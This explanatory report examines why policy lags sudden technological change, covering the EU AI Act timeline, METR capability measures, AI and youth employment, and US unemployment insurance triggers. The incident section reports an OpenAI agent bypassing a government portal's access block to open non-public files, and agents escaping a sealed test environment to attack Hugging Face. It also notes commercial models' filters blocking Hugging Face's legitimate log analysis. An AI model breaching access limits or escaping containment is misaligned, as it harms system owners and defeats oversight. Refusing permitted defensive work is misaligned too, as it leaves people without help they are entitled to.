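# Preparing policy for sudden technological change: mass unemployment, design-ahead engineering, brain emulation and self-improving AI

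## Why does policy fall behind when technology jumps?

Governments usually regulate a technology after its effects have become visible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives the example of cars. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, though the rules did eventually catch up. According to the article, catching up counts as success only if the environment is resilient enough to avoid collapse or irreparable damage in the meantime. Catching up also takes years. A capability jump is a large increase in what a technology can do, within a time that is short compared with the time needed to make a law, so it may not leave governments those years.

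The alternative is anticipatory policy, which means the measures, powers, plans or institutions that a government puts in place before the event they address. This preparation takes money and attention, and some of the events will never happen. Whether a government needs it depends first on two lengths of time.

### The response window and the policy lag

The response window is the time from the first usable sign of a change until its effects become hard to reverse. The policy lag is the time from that sign until a measure takes effect. Policy is late when the lag is longer than the window.

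Policy lags because governments take time to notice a change, decide on a response and carry it out. Economists have long divided the response to a recession in much this way, and OpenStax's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy*, a textbook chapter, calls the parts the recognition, legislative and implementation lags. A downturn takes some months to show up in the statistics, and it takes a few more to confirm that it is not a blip. The legislature then has to pass a law, and agencies need time to get the money and start the programmes.

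Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new technology leaves 12 months for policy to respond. Officials take 4 months to notice, the legislature takes 10 to pass a law and the responsible agency takes 6 to carry it out. The law takes effect after 20 months, eight months too late. The table shows how different kinds of preparation would change that total.

| What exists beforehand | Noticing | Deciding | Carrying out | Total (months) | Against a 12-month window |
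|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 8 late |
| A drafted bill that still needs a vote | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 1 late |
| A law in force with an automatic trigger | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 2 to spare |
| The same law, and an agency ready to run it | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 to spare |

An automatic trigger is a rule that starts or widens a measure, without a new vote, when a stated indicator crosses a stated value. It removes the time spent deciding from the lag but doesn't shorten the other steps. If the window were 5 months instead of 12, the law with the trigger would still come 5 months late, because the agency's work alone takes longer than that window.

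The economist Milton Friedman described this limit in *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948, reposted in 2019). He granted that writing tax changes in advance removes any delay in choosing them, but noted that someone must still inform taxpayers and collectors, print or circulate new forms and give everybody time to adjust their procedures. Public spending on goods and services was even slower, in his view, however much planning had been done. He thought automatic measures could eliminate the noticing lag, but he meant taxes and benefits that move with people's incomes, whereas a trigger tied to a published statistic cannot act until the statistic comes out. Friedman also counted the time a measure needs to affect the economy once it is in force, which the table leaves out, and he doubted that any legal reform could shorten it.

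### Two explanations: speed and knowledge

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, made a much-cited version of this claim in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that technology is speeding up while the law is, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures gridlocked, regulation "ossified" and courts moving very slowly. As a result, he argued, some problems fall under outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

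One of Marchant's examples of a rule that stopped fitting involves hardly any new technology. Andrew Askland retells it in his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, which also contains Marchant's chapter. The US Congress tied the duties of areas with dirty air to the ozone standard then in force. It made no allowance for a change in that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Enforcing the old duties under a new standard would have been absurd.

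The other half of the claim, that technology is accelerating, has weaker support than it may seem to. Marchant's evidence is largely growth curves for computing power, DNA sequencing, brain scanner resolution, internet connections and nanotechnology patents. These curves measure output rather than the number of new questions legislatures face, and a chip with twice as many transistors may raise none. The general trend matters less for a capability jump, because a single change can leave policy behind if it arrives before lawmakers can respond.

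The Collingridge dilemma, an older and separate idea, is that a technology's effects are unknown early on, and by the time they are known, the technology is hard to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to most technology regulation, quotes at length his formula, the first half of which is "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". His example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed its design and use without much trouble, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, people and institutions had arranged themselves around the car, and industries had an interest in keeping it as it was.

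The same blog describes the dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem that puts more weight on social causes and implicitly recommends controlling new technologies early. Both claims seem wrong. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the dilemma because it would not know what to put in the law. The reverse can also happen. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a technology can be entirely new while its dangers are familiar, because the pollutants and materials involved obey well-understood chemistry. Regulators then know what to do and only have to do it in time.

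Collingridge's own remedies mostly differed from the hidden recommendation. Genus and Stirling list several in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: keeping a range of technical options open, choosing technologies that still perform well despite errors, and managing entrenchment. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure.

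The pacing problem is that the lag is too long, whereas the dilemma is that the window may be too short. If the first usable sign appears only when the effects are already hard to reverse, a government has almost no window, and faster legislation would not help. It needs either earlier signs or a technology that stays reversible for longer, which Collingridge's remedies are meant to provide.

### Why legislatures act late

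Some of the delay is deliberate. Karanai Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for the American Academy of Actuaries, calls it a planned and constructive lag, in which regulators hold back because early rules could stifle a useful technology, or prove a wasted effort if the technology fizzles out. But hard evidence of risk comes only with wide use. The dilemma therefore makes the pacing problem worse, because a regulator who waits for that evidence uses up the time available to act.

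Uncertain evidence is also open to political pressure. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch the stock can bear. Those who profit from fishing press for an optimistic estimate, so the fleet tends to take too much even where laws exist to stop it. The same pressure can arise with a new technology, where the people who profit are often also the ones who understand it. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, a 2025 editorial by Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues in an information-systems journal, observes that many regulators lack the expertise to audit the AI models they would oversee.

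Policy is also slowed by veto points, the stages at which somebody can stop or delay a measure. In the US Congress, according to OpenStax, a spending or tax bill passes through committees, hearings, negotiations and votes before it reaches the president, and many such bills take effect only in the next budget year. An agency that writes a rule must usually assemble a record strong enough to survive a court challenge. These stages block many bad laws, but they also favour those who want no action, a group that grows as a technology spreads and more firms depend on it. The estimate of ten months to reach a decision may therefore apply only in a technology's early days.

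The people who would gain from early action are poorly placed to ask for it. The benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete and immediate and to go to identifiable people, while the harms are delayed and scattered over many who do not expect them. In *Governing for the long term*, the political scientist Alan Jacobs (2011) studies when elected governments nevertheless accept sacrifices now for benefits later. He names three hurdles: the electoral risk that comes from voters' scarce attention, the difficulty of predicting long-term effects, and institutional capacity. Prediction is especially difficult for measures against a capability jump, because a legislator cannot even say in which decade the benefit would arrive.

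Finally, attention follows crises. The best figures come from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US disaster spending with election returns and found that voters reward the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. It estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 in future damage. From 1985 to 2010, the federal government put 3% of its disaster-related spending into preparedness and 97% into relief, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021).

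Voters may not deserve all the blame. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* puts part of it on legislators, who assume that the public prefers relief and spend accordingly. It also gives a wider range for the return on preparedness, $4 to $15 per dollar. Both findings can be true, because a person can favour flood defences and still not notice, on election day, that they prevented a flood. How far this applies to technology is a matter of judgement. Floods and storms recur, so officials can estimate what preparation saves, and voters have seen one before. Neither is true of an unprecedented event, which suggests that the imbalance between relief and preparedness would be worse there, though the disaster data cannot show it.

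### Fast changes with and without warning

Institutions can have years to prepare for a sudden change if the warning comes early. Programmers knew for years that many computer systems stored the year as two digits and might fail on 1 January 2000, so they had years to respond to a change that would take one night. Most institutions had much less warning of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and Italy and the European Union had no usable sign until people were adopting it. Currie and colleagues recount that within months people were using it in schools, law and healthcare and Italy had temporarily banned it over privacy, and that the European Union later sped up its negotiations on the AI Act to deal with the kind of model behind it.

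The length of the window depends on warning as much as on speed. Friedman noted that an accurate forecast could make the noticing lag negative, because officials could act before the need arose, but he advised against relying on forecasts because forecasters had a poor record. The warning must also be usable. Specialists may see a change coming for a decade while a legislature sees nothing it could act on. Their knowledge lengthens the window only if somebody has decided beforehand which observation should trigger a response and what that response should be.

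Speed can come about in several ways, and four possible changes illustrate them.

Unemployment could surge within a few quarters if employers all adopted an existing capability. The people they laid off would lose their pay at once, while statistics and legislation moved at their usual speed. In the United States, much of the first strain would fall on unemployment insurance, which states run under federal rules and which pays people for a limited time after they lose a job through no fault of their own.

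Design-ahead speeds up change because engineers design products in detail before the means to make them exist. Manufacturers can then build the products as soon as those means arrive. The designs may pile up harmlessly for years and form an overhang, a stock of unused inputs that becomes usable suddenly when a missing piece arrives.

A brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Developing one requires laboratory work that outsiders can follow, such as mapping neurons and their connections. But the first working emulation would be software, so its owners could copy it as fast as they could find computers to run it.

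Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then continue the research. If each round takes less time than the one before, governments will have less and less time to respond, and a government that bases its plans on the previous round will expect more time than it has. In the extreme case, an intelligence explosion would compress years of AI progress into months or less. The early rounds might take place inside a few companies, where a legislature could see little of them.

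## How long do governments take to respond?

The last section used an invented lag of 20 months. The European Union's AI Act, a single law covering AI in most parts of the economy, provides real figures.

### The AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for. Systems for listed "high-risk" uses, such as police assessments of whether a person will reoffend, would have to meet requirements on risk management and data quality, while most others would face few or none. Tekla Emborg points out in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) that the draft did not define general-purpose AI, meaning models like the one behind ChatGPT that people can use for almost any task. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal. Negotiators were still fighting over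 how to treat such models in the last weeks of talks, in December 2023.

The final law does cover them. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages, according to the law firm Cooley. Companies that provide general-purpose models took on duties in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The national authorities that police other AI systems got their powers on the same day. Data Protection Report (2026) adds that, in practice, each authority can start only once its member state has set it up.

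| Step | Date | Full months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 19 |
| Negotiators agree on a text that covers general-purpose models | December 2023 | 31 |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties start for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
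| Duties start for high-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

The policy lag starts at the first usable sign, though, which for general-purpose models was probably ChatGPT rather than the proposal. The law came into force 20 months after ChatGPT's release, and it took another 24 months before anyone could enforce this part of it, for a total lag of 44 months. The lag would be longer if GPT-3 was already a usable sign in 2020. The EU had a head start, because a bill on AI was already going through its institutions when ChatGPT appeared.

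The last two dates in the table replaced earlier ones. The rules were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems in August 2026 and to AI built into products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that pushed both dates back, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that member states' governments gave their final approval on 29 June 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the package took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems.

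The delay came about because companies needed technical standards explaining how to comply, and the EU's standards committee had not finished them. The Commission had first wanted the duties to start only after a decision that such compliance tools were available, which would have worked much like an automatic trigger. The Council, where the governments sit, and the Parliament wanted fixed dates and got them, according to ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here*. Fixed dates let companies plan, but they can arrive before the standards are ready, as had just happened.

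The amendments took about eight months, compared with 39 for the original law. Their much narrower scope probably helped, as did the extra time they gave affected companies and the deadline everyone shared. The EU can therefore legislate in under a year, but in this case it did so mostly to postpone requirements.

Emborg discusses one way to decide faster. In May 2023 the European Parliament proposed letting the Commission add whole new areas to the high-risk list without a new law. The Commission's own draft allowed it to change only the specific uses listed within each area. The obvious objection is that it is undemocratic for officials to extend a law that elected politicians wrote. Emborg answers that Parliament and the Council can still block any such extension or take the power back. She supports the idea but doubts that it would be enough.

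### From signature to effect

American states have passed AI laws faster, and the time between signature and effect varies a lot. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most capable models, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). That is about a year and a half after the vote and a year after the signature. California's SB 53, a similar law, was signed in September 2025 and took effect three months later, in January 2026.

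Some of the gap is useful because companies have to write safety plans and train staff, and New York has to set up an office to receive their reports. But California's example suggests that a full year isn't necessary, at least for a law that mainly requires developers to publish and report information.

Congress has been slower than either state. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists several federal AI proposals that were still pending after the November elections. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would expand the reporting of safety incidents and override only less strict state laws. A sponsor was reportedly still rewriting it, and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Bills that fail to pass before a new Congress sits in January have to start again.

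### How far AI moved in the same time

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a rough measure of how fast their abilities grow, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays experts to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system, fits a curve of its success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures how hard a task the system can manage, not how long the system works, which is usually much less.

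OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the measure. METR found a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

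These rates allow a simple sum. The horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power of (months passed ÷ doubling time). The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force:

- at seven months per doubling, 39 ÷ 7 is about 5.6 doublings, a factor of about 48;
- at four months per doubling, 39 ÷ 4 is 9.75 doublings, a factor of about 860.

The lower figure, a factor of 48, better fits the years when the EU was negotiating, since most of them came before the trend sped up. The higher figure, a factor of 860, applies to a law proposed now if the faster rate holds for another 39 months, and nobody knows whether it will. Starting from 16 hours, the lower factor would mean tasks of about 19 working weeks, and the higher one would mean about seven years of full-time work. At the faster rate, task length would grow by a factor of 8 even in the one year between the signing of New York's law and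 its taking effect.

METR has no way to check numbers that large. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because only 31 of the 228 take a human eight hours or longer, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026). The values below that limit are uncertain too. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) estimates that errors in the human times might inflate the best models' horizons enough to justify a cut of about 30%, and does not rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut. A 30% cut would shift the timing by only about half a doubling, or two months at the faster rate. An error in the doubling time itself would matter much more.

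A horizon 48 times as long does not make AI 48 times as dangerous or useful. The tasks come mostly from software work, and in a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter. The tasks are also tidier than real jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. When METR had people judge the whole result instead, AI systems did substantially worse. A system that fails half the time is also of limited use where mistakes have serious consequences.

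Risk also tends to rise in steps. If a certain kind of cyberattack takes a skilled person 20 hours, a rise in the horizon from 1 minute to 48 minutes has little effect on the risk of that attack, while a rise from 10 hours to 30 might greatly increase it. The calculation does show how out of date a description of AI can be by the time a law based on it takes effect. The problem is worst when the law depends on the description, as the first draft of the AI Act did by assuming that each system has one purpose.

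Governments would also have trouble noticing a capability jump, because the measure they would rely on has reached the top of its range. METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, that it may skip some models, and that its list should not be treated as complete.

### How late the news reaches a government

Two incidents in 2026 provide dates for the part of the lag before a problem is noticed. In both, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) broke into a computer system without permission.

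On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending in an internal test reached a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent bypassed the block and opened non-public files. OpenAI told the government 84 days later (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*), on 10 September.

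Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened in between from emails and text messages the government later released. While reviewing past agent runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

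The email went to a public mailbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked the mailbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. The news took roughly 93 days from the intrusion to reach the prime minister's office: up to 55 before OpenAI recorded the intrusion, another 29 before it told Australia, and 9 inside the government.

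A faster parliament would not have saved any of those days. The government's own nine days look short by comparison only because its agencies had missed the intrusion. An inquiry was to examine how they missed it, according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

OpenAI was looking through its old records because of another incident. From 9 to 13 July, by the dates in Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after escaping from a test environment that OpenAI had meant to keep sealed. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible. That was eight days after the attack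 ended and 12 after it began. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains that OpenAI then began a wide review of its models' behaviour, which turned up the Medicare intrusion. Without the July attack, the June intrusion might have stayed unknown for much longer.

Hugging Face learned of the attack sooner because it was watching its own servers. It could establish what had happened there, but it depended on OpenAI to find out whose agent had done it. There may have been an earlier chance, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had indications beforehand. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, the models' safety filters blocked the work, and the team had to switch to a model it could run itself.

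Two incidents at one company can't establish a typical delay. They may also make the record look better than it is, because undiscovered intrusions can't be counted. In both cases, the developer held the evidence.

On 24 September, the day the Australian government made the incident public, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published its *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review of reporting duties, information sharing between agencies and whether existing law was adequate. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator, with penalties for companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But the review recommended only that officials consider reporting deadlines. The recommendations create no duty and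 set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce its legislation in 2027.

The delay did little harm this time. The agent opened no patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred, though a break-in this mild would probably not count.

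### Eighteen days in 2008

Legislatures can act far faster than any of this. Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a draft bill of about three pages asking for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. The House of Representatives voted the bill down on 29 September, and share prices fell sharply the same day. Both chambers then passed an amended version, and President George W. Bush signed it on 3 October, 18 days after the bankruptcy. By the end of October the Treasury had bought shares in several of the country's largest banks.

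The damage was visible in the markets every day, so nobody had to be persuaded that something was wrong. Members of Congress who voted no saw an apparent result within hours, which rarely happens with a vote on regulation. The leaders of both parties supported the bill. The law left most of the difficult choices to the Treasury, which could therefore switch from buying mortgage assets to buying bank shares without going back to Congress. The money went to a limited number of institutions that officials already supervised. Paying millions of individuals is much harder to organise, as the pandemic unemployment payments of 2020 showed.

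The Treasury had also done some preparation. In April 2008 two of its officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a memo called "Break the Glass" on what the government could do if the banking system needed rescuing. Its options included buying mortgage assets and buying shares in banks. Officials still had to decide what to do in September, but they already had a set of written options.

The 18-day count also makes the response look faster than it was. The authorities had already arranged the rescue of another investment bank, Bear Stearns, in March. If that was the first usable sign, the law took more than six months to pass, and a deep recession followed anyway. Congress acted only once the crisis was undeniable, though it then decided very fast.

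Passing an AI law this quickly would be harder. In 2008 the main tool was money, which a government can hand over quickly and may get back, whereas somebody has to work out the technical content of a safety rule first. An AI incident also may not create the same pressure to act. The Medicare intrusion was the first known case of an AI agent breaking into an Australian government system, but it did so little visible harm that the government could put off its legislation until the following year.

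## How could a surge in unemployment outrun the safety net?

Automation has usually spread over years or decades, giving workers time to find other jobs and governments time to notice. But employers don't have to cut a job as soon as a machine can do it. If many wait and then cut jobs at the same time, a technology that spreads gradually can still cause a sudden rise in unemployment.

### How slow automation could lead to sudden layoffs

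An employer who could replace some staff with AI may prefer to leave vacancies unfilled, because layoffs require expensive severance pay, frighten the people who stay, and interrupt work while the office is reorganised. Unemployment hardly rises at this stage because few people lose their jobs, although those looking for their first job find fewer openings.

Employers have more reason to automate during a recession, because falling sales force them to cut costs and reorganising interrupts less work. Recessions also hit most employers at about the same time. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of recessions. That figure is for earlier kinds of automation, and AI may not follow the same pattern.

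Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company employs 100 clerks and that each year AI becomes able to do the work of four more of them. The company leaves one vacancy a year unfilled, so after five years it has 95 clerks but needs only 80. A recession then reduces its work by a tenth, so it needs 72 and lays off 23 people at once. Without AI, the same recession would have eliminated 10 jobs, and all 10 would have returned in the recovery. With AI, only 8 return. The other 15 were a kind of overhang, jobs the company could already have done without but kept until the recession.

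Layoffs on this scale would also make the recession worse. People who lose their pay spend less, so other businesses lose sales and cut jobs too. Income and payroll tax revenue would fall just as many people claimed benefits at once. People with similar skills would compete for the same few openings, so finding work would probably take longer than usual. Central banks normally help by cutting interest rates, but they may be reluctant to do so when inflation is high. In early December 2026, observers widely expected the US Federal Reserve to raise its rate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026).

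None of this has to happen. If the company had left four vacancies a year unfilled instead of one, it would have had no surplus clerks when the recession came. AI may also help companies grow and hire. Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, says the firms that spend the most on AI subscriptions are also hiring the most, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). But growing firms tend to buy more of everything, so this doesn't show that AI caused the hiring.

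The American labour market in late 2026 somewhat resembles the first stage of this scenario. ETV Bharat's *US Unemployment Claims Tumble To 181,000, Lowest Since 1969* (2026) explains that economists call it "low-hire, low-fire", meaning that employers lay off few people but are also slow to hire. High interest rates and uncertainty over trade policy could produce the same pattern without any AI.

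### What the labour market shows so far

Unemployment can stay low even when hiring is weak. The US rate was 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Over the same month, 178,000 people left the labour force, meaning they were neither working nor looking for work. The Los Angeles Times reports that some economists think the country could hold unemployment steady with almost no new jobs, because more people are retiring and fewer immigrants are arriving.

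The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two countrywide studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible link between AI and changes in overall employment. Any early effect is more likely to appear among young workers, because employers can stop hiring without dismissing anyone.

The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 using data from the payroll company ADP. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The study ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, then compared employment in the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

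Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the less exposed occupations, it grew by about 10%. The study's headline gap of 19% means that employment in the more exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025.

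Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap came mainly from less hiring rather than from people leaving or losing jobs. It was concentrated where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and absent where they mostly use it to help them do the task. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job losses.

They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they list several reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires. Some of the exposed occupations were already following a different trend before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs, than in national surveys.

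Data on the unemployment rate are less alarming. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. It compares June to August 2026 with earlier summers, because unemployment in this group always rises after graduation. The rate was 7.3%. In the previous four summers it had ranged from 6.3% in 2022 to 7.8% in 2024, according to Infobae.

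The official unemployment rate leaves out graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking. When Fairlie and Wu then included them, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still showed no statistically significant increase in 2026. Recent graduates also hadn't clearly done worse than older graduates or young people without degrees. Similarly, *Class of 2026*, from the think tank EPI, finds that unemployment has risen over three years for young workers both with and without degrees, which suggests that AI is not the main cause.

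Both findings can be true. Payroll records count the jobs in an occupation, while the unemployment rate counts people who have no job at all. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager widens the gap in the first study but doesn't raise unemployment in the second. A household survey also includes far fewer young graduates than ADP's records do, so it could miss a modest change.

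In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) propose remote work as a rival explanation. Beginners need supervision and learn from colleagues nearby, and both are harder when people work from home, so employers may prefer experienced staff. Lambert and Schindler tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order.

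Lambert and Schindler found that AI exposure and remote work, considered separately, were each associated with a larger fall in the share of new hires going to junior workers. By 2025, that share had fallen by around five percentage points more in occupations well above the average exposure to AI than in those well below it. The result for remote work was about the same. When they estimated both effects together, the remote work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero. The New York Fed also linked graduate unemployment to remote work rather than AI, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

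The timing supports them too. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that graduates' difficulties began similarly early.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reply that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work, and it has kept widening since 2025, the last year in Lambert and Schindler's data. So AI probably didn't start the decline in junior hiring, but it may be adding to it now. Lambert and Schindler studied only the balance between junior and senior hires, so they do not rule out large effects on employment. The cause matters for policy because employers can learn to supervise beginners remotely, whereas a job that AI has taken over may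 not return.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment was then around 4%, according to Marketplace's *The tough job market for new college grads* (2025). It rose to about 4.5% that November and has since fallen back to 4.0%.

The early end of Amodei's range passed in May 2026 without anything like the rise he described, and the late end is May 2030. Reaching 10% by then would mean a rise of six points in 42 months. That is possible, since unemployment rose five points in 22 months between December 2007 and October 2009. But it took a severe financial crisis to cause that rise, and the current figures show no sign of one that large. Fairlie and Wu report that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said he expected AI to have displaced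 more workers by now. However, they warn that graduates in 2027 and later could fare worse than the class of 2026 if companies use AI more intensively.

### Who can claim unemployment insurance, and for how long

To qualify for unemployment insurance, workers must have lost a job through no fault of their own, have earned enough over a set period, generally 12 months, and be looking for work. The payments replace only part of their wages, and states set the amount and duration. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that most states pay for up to 26 weeks, Massachusetts for up to 30, and Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina for at most 12.

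These rules leave out many of the people AI might affect first. A graduate who has never had a job can't claim benefits, even if many employers have stopped hiring. Freelancers and gig workers usually can't either, because employers pay the tax that funds the benefits and these workers legally have no employer. People who do qualify often don't apply, partly because the rules are confusing and the forms are complicated. Almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people didn't apply, according to a 2022 report by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that Equitable Growth cites.

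About 1.73 million people were receiving benefits in the week to 21 November 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US weekly jobless claims drop to more than 57-year low* (2026). That was roughly one in four of the estimated 6.9 million unemployed. Some of the others had used up their benefits, since 28% of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs*.

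Each state keeps the payroll tax it collects for unemployment benefits in its own trust fund, which should build up in good years and shrink in bad ones. A state that runs out can borrow from the federal government to keep paying benefits, but it must repay the loan, and federal taxes on its employers rise if it takes too long. After the recession of 2007–2009, many states reduced their benefits.

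The United States already has an automatic trigger for longer benefits. Extended Benefits, a programme Congress created in 1970, normally adds up to 13 weeks of payments in a state with high unemployment, or up to 20 weeks in some cases. People in states with short regular benefits get fewer extra weeks. The basic trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the number of people receiving regular benefits as a share of the workers the insurance covers. It has two conditions:

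- the rate must average at least 5% over 13 weeks;
- it must also be at least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years, a condition known as the look-back rule.

States can add other triggers. One requires the ordinary unemployment rate to average at least 6.5% over three months and to be at least 110% of its level in the same months of either of the previous two years. If the average reaches 8% and meets the same 110% test, the state can pay the 20 weeks of benefits.

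The look-back rule can end extended payments while unemployment is still high. Suppose a state's ordinary unemployment rate jumps from 4% to 10% and stays there. Under the optional trigger, extended payments can start in the first year and continue in the second, because 10% is well above the 4% of two years before. By the third year, the rate two years earlier is also 10%, so payments stop. The rule makes some sense for ordinary recessions, which end, but it is poorly suited to automation that removes jobs permanently.

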